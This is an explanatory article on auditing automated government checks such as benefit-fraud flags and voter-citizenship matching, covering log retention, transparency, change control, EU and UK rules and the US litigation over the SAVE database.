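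A failed replay is still useful because it may reveal an unrecorded change to the rule. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so an auditor should repeat the request perhaps 20 times. If the logged answer was "moved" and the model repeats it 19 times, that answer was typical, but if it does so only 11 times, the flag was close to a coin toss. The supplier may withdraw the model after a few years, leaving the auditor with only the stored reply and the passage it quoted. An agency that uses an open-weight model can avoid this by keeping a copy.

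An honest explanation to Ruth of why her payment was suspended would include how the flag was reviewed, as well as why it was raised. Her payment stopped because a reviewer upheld the flag in under two minutes without opening April's pay record.

### What auditors can find with different access

Outsiders often have only the list of flagged people. In October 2026 the Trump administration sued California for missing a 48-hour deadline to review 20,000 voters the administration had flagged as likely noncitizens, according to KSAT's *9th Circuit questions DOJ demand to set aside 20,000 California mail ballots* (2026). Meeting the deadline would have meant checking about seven names a minute for the full 48 hours.

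Los Angeles County staff reviewed 200 records from the list. They found cancelled or inactive registrations, people who had never voted, and voters who appeared to have been born in the US. The apparent US births are good evidence that some people were wrongly flagged. The cancelled registrations suggest that the list was a poor basis for deciding whose ballots to set aside, though they don't show that those people are citizens. The list alone can't show whether the errors came from matching the wrong people, outdated citizenship data or an old copy of the voter roll.

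| What the auditor wants to know | Outputs only | Outputs and logs | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many flags are right | Yes, with outside evidence | Yes, with outside evidence | Yes, with outside evidence |
| Whether some districts get more flags | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How many cases the check missed | No, unless the unflagged records are available | Yes, with outside evidence | Yes, with outside evidence |
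| Which step caused a wrong flag | Rarely | Usually | Usually |
| Whether reviewers read the files | No | Partly | Partly |
| What the system would do with a different record | No | Only for simple rules | Yes |

Auditors with full access can inspect the code and run the system on their own test records. In West Bengal, an auditor could have entered the same fictitious voter twice, as Xalxo and as Khalkho, and checked whether the software reported a mismatch. An afternoon of such tests before the notices went out would probably have exposed the spelling problem.

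Auditors need outside evidence even when they have full access, because good software run on an outdated file gives outdated answers. The logs also come from the agency under audit, so auditors could usefully ask 50 flagged people for the letters they received and compare the dates with the log.

### How long to keep the log

Agencies can act on events from long ago, as Robodebt did with work from five years before. An agency that expects people to find payslips that old should still have a record of why it is asking. Appeals also take years, so the agency should keep its logs long enough for a tribunal to examine them.

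But a complete log is also a second copy of everybody's data. For the heating allowance, it would hold the pay and circumstances of 400,000 people, nearly all of whom did nothing to attract attention, and continuous vetting would add another copy every month. Someone could steal the log, or a later government could use it for another purpose. A caseworker who finds a withdrawn flag may also wonder whether it was justified. EU and UK data protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than the purpose requires.

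These arguments apply mostly to different people, which makes a compromise possible. The agency can keep the entries of the 5,200 people it flagged until nobody can appeal and it can no longer reclaim money. It can keep a random 5,000 of the others for auditors, and delete the rest once the audit of the run is finished. That leaves 10,200 entries, under 3% of the total. But if someone later finds a fault that made the check miss people, the agency can't trace them all through the old extracts. That risk seems acceptable for a heating allowance, but less so for a check on people who work with children.

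For the entries it keeps, the agency can store names and National Insurance numbers in a separate file that most auditors never need. It should record every search of the log and forbid staff from using the log to choose whom to investigate.

### How much to publish

A smuggler who learns that the police look for long, expensive routes will book a direct flight. Someone who knows the threshold of a fraud score can experiment until their score falls just below it. The ten-million-record check correctly flags 4,750 people. If publication let one in five of them escape in this way, the 950 missed cases would cost £2.85 million, at £3,000 each.

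However, people can't dispute a rule they can't see. Outsiders also find faults that agencies miss or ignore, as reporters did with the Bengali surnames and the "munchable" contracts. And an agency can cite the risk of evasion to hide a rule that is merely embarrassing.

Keeping a rule secret is more useful when people can easily change what it checks, such as travel bookings or the wording of a CV. Knowing how a match against the register of deaths works doesn't help anyone avoid it. Publishing a limit that is already in the law, like the allowance's £1,500 a month, reveals nothing new.

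The agency can publish its data sources, the legal test, the number of flags, the override rate, the measured error rates and the evidence needed to clear a flag. It can keep thresholds and scoring weights confidential while they are in use and publish them after replacing them. In the meantime, an independent auditor should have access to everything and be free to say publicly that a rule is bad without disclosing the rule. The agency can also check a small random sample of records, regardless of whether the rules flag them, so that people who know the threshold can't be sure of avoiding a check.

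A flagged person should always learn which facts about them the check used. The EU's Court of Justice ruled similarly in February 2025, in a case where a phone company had refused to give a customer in Austria a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the assessment had used their data, and that a formula alone wasn't enough. If a company claims that the details are a trade secret, it must show them to the regulator or the court, which decides how much to share with the person.

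### Changing a check that is already running

HMRC's Child Benefit rollout had no single senior official in charge, so nobody was responsible for asking whether several changes together had made the check a different one. One named person should be responsible for each check and have the power to stop it. Before the first run, that person should sign a written numerical risk limit, such as stopping the check if wrongful suspensions reach 300.

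Any change to the data, the rules, the model, the staff or the letters should need new approval. HMRC's temporary staff and longer form showed why changes to staff and letters should be included.

A request to change the rules or the model should include a test of the old and new versions on the same extract. The two versions can flag similar numbers of people but differ on who they flag. Suppose the old version flags 5,200 people and the new one 5,220. If 1,400 people appear only on the new list and 1,380 only on the old one, the results differ for 2,780 people, and somebody should read a sample from both groups before approving the change.

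A supplier may update a model, or another department may widen the range of dates in its file, without the agency requesting it. To detect software changes, the agency can put 50 invented records with known answers into every run and hold back all action if any answer differs. These records won't reveal changes in the real data, so the system should also compare each new file with the last one on the dates covered, the share of blank fields, the share of records linked and the flags per district. If a monthly run normally produces 5,200 flags, chance alone might move the total by about 145 either way. If a run produces 5,900, the agency should find out why before sending any letters.

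A faulty check can hurt people while staff wait for approval to fix it. Staff should therefore be able to pause a run or restore payments immediately and get approval afterwards. Any action that could flag somebody new needs approval first.

### European and British law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act will require some of this, but not until 2 December 2027 for the uses that matter most here. Its list of high-risk uses includes deciding who qualifies for essential benefits and whether to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them, filtering job applications, scoring creditworthiness (but not detecting financial fraud), and certain police and migration uses, such as assessing the risk a traveller poses. Removing ineligible people from a voter roll isn't on the list, because the entry on elections covers systems meant to influence how people vote. A supplier can argue that a listed system isn't high-risk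 because it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, but that argument fails if the system profiles people, as many batch checks do.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require suppliers and users to keep the logs they control for at least six months. A family that loses a payment in August may not reach a tribunal until the following spring, when the logs could already have been deleted. The Act gives detailed rules on what to record only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. For other uses it gives general purposes, such as spotting risks, so an agency could perhaps comply with a log that has too little detail to explain Ruth's flag.

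Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies, and some private ones, to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. The assessment covers who will be affected, how often the system will run, the likely harms, the human oversight and what happens when something goes wrong. Public bodies must put a summary in an EU database, though entries on policing and migration go into a section that the public can't see. The Act as passed in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems they already used comply, unless the design changed significantly.

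Until then, the General Data Protection Regulation fills part of the gap. It requires an organisation to carry out an impact assessment before using extensive automated evaluation to make decisions that seriously affect people, even if the software is simple.

The UK relies on the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which public bodies publish a record of what a tool does, who is responsible for it, what data it uses, how people oversee it and its risks. Government departments and many of their agencies must comply, but the requirement is policy rather than law, so someone who finds no record has little basis for a legal challenge. The standard is aimed at AI and complex algorithms, so a plain data match like HMRC's travel check may fall outside it. Records also describe the tool but not its results. The Disclosure and Barring Service's record, for example, gives no accuracy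 figure. Agencies could add the number of flags and the override rate each year at almost no cost.

### The US Privacy Act

The American law, the Privacy Act of 1974, is older and in some ways stricter. Besides its rules on verifying matches, it requires federal agencies to publish a notice for each system of records. The notice must say whose data the system holds, who may receive the data and how people can contest their entries. As a form of change control, the agency must also announce any new use of the data at least 30 days in advance and invite public comments.

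Agencies must also keep records accurate, timely and complete enough to be fair to the person. They need that person's consent to disclose a record unless an exception applies. The broadest exception is for a "routine use", which must be compatible with the agency's purpose in collecting the data. Agencies must log most disclosures, keep the log for at least five years, and tell recipients about later corrections to the record. Few laws require anything closer to the log described above, but most of these duties don't bind state governments, which decide what happens to a flagged voter.

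### The SAVE case: what the agencies knew

Sooknanan (2026) applied these rules to the overhaul of SAVE in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*. The League, a voting rights organisation, and EPIC had sued in September 2025. The judge's opinion of 22 June 2026 gives an unusually full account of how the government changed a check on this scale.

After President Trump's order of March 2025, the Department of Homeland Security and the Social Security Administration signed an agreement on 15 May and launched the new system a week later, without publishing a notice. They published notices on 31 October and 12 November, after the lawsuit had begun. Under the department's notice, the modified system took effect on publication, and its new routine uses began on 1 December, the last day for comments and more than six months after the launch.

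Internal privacy reviews from July and September 2025 recorded that the changes were "not in compliance" with the Privacy Act and warned that "[s]hortfalls in data accuracy" in the Social Security records could cause false results. The Social Security Administration had cautioned that its citizenship data might not be current if used for another purpose. People don't have to report a change of citizenship until they ask for a replacement card or claim a benefit.

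Officials had documented the system's faults, but the Department of Homeland Security still ran it on the assumption that the data were accurate. The department's standard agreement required election officials to ask a voter for proof of citizenship after any result other than "U.S. citizen", even an inconclusive one. A system owner with a written risk limit would have had to respond to those faults.

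Four naturalised citizens in Texas gave sworn statements that their Social Security records were wrong and that officials had asked them for proof. Two supplied it and kept their registrations, and the other two had theirs cancelled. The D.C. Circuit's later ruling in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026) mentions a Virginia voter who tried but failed to correct their Social Security record before the November 2025 elections.

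### The ruling and the government's answer

Sooknanan found the modified system unlawful on several grounds:

- The Social Security Act forbids officials to disclose Social Security numbers and related records that they hold under laws passed since October 1990. The government hadn't argued that the system complied with this, so she treated the point as conceded.
- The Social Security Administration had collected the data to run benefits and establish who may work. Checking voters was not a compatible use under the Privacy Act.
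- The agencies had not given 30 days' notice or considered comments before the launch.
- The decision was arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging federal agencies. The agencies hadn't considered people who left old records uncorrected because they had no idea that anyone would use them for voting.

Her order set aside both notices and the modified system. She wrote in a footnote that the agencies had evidently broken the Privacy Act's accuracy rules as well, but she didn't base her decision on that, so by her reasoning the system would have been unlawful even with perfect data.

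According to the opinion, the explanations in the autumn notices couldn't justify a launch in May, because a US court judges an agency by the reasons it gave when it acted. A short approval signed before a run is therefore more useful in defending the run than a long memo written afterwards.

The government replied that the states, not SAVE, had caused any harm to voters. Texas added that it does not cancel anyone's registration on a SAVE response alone. States do make the cancellations, but the department's own agreement told them to demand proof, and the judge counted that demand as an injury. The government had a stronger argument that immigration laws of 1986 and 1996 authorised the system. Its *Emergency motion for an immediate administrative stay and stay pending appeal* (2026) argued that nothing in the law prevents it from telling states whether it can verify a voter's citizenship.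 But it is unclear whether a duty to answer states' questions also permits the government to search the Social Security files of millions of people at a time.

### The appeal and the stay

On 4 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one not to suspend the ruling during the appeal. The government's main arguments about the Social Security Act were new, and the majority wouldn't grant emergency relief on points that no court had fully examined. Some of them might require new findings about what information passes at each step, from Social Security to Homeland Security and then to the states, which could be established quickly from a good log.

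The dissenting judge, Gregory Katsas, thought the ban didn't apply because the agency keeps these records under laws from before 1990, according to *Here We Go Again* (2026), an article on the conservative site RedState. This is a serious point, since Social Security numbers date from the 1930s. The article also reports that a federal judge in Florida had meanwhile ordered the department to restore the new features for four states under a settlement, so the department faced conflicting orders.

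The Supreme Court intervened on 25 September with an unsigned opinion saying that the challengers' claims "likely lack merit" and that the government must respond when election officials ask it to verify a voter's citizenship, as CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database* reports. The majority relied on the 1996 law, according to Reichmann's *SupCo greenlights national citizenship database ahead of midterms*. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, writing for the three dissenters, objected that the Court was interpreting provisions it had never considered, without full briefing or a hearing, and that it had ignored the harm to lawful voters.

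The stay in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) lasts until the appeals court rules and the Supreme Court deals with any further petition, according to the Supreme Court docket, which had no later entry on 29 November. The June ruling is therefore suspended but not overturned, and the government may use the modified system in the meantime.

The stay had limited effect before the midterm elections on 3 November, because federal law bars states from systematically removing voters in the 90 days before a federal election. The administration and some Republican state officials dispute that the ban protects noncitizens who were never entitled to register, according to Texas Public Radio's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). Now that the midterms are over, the ban no longer prevents most states from running their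 whole rolls through SAVE again and acting on the flags while the appeal continues.
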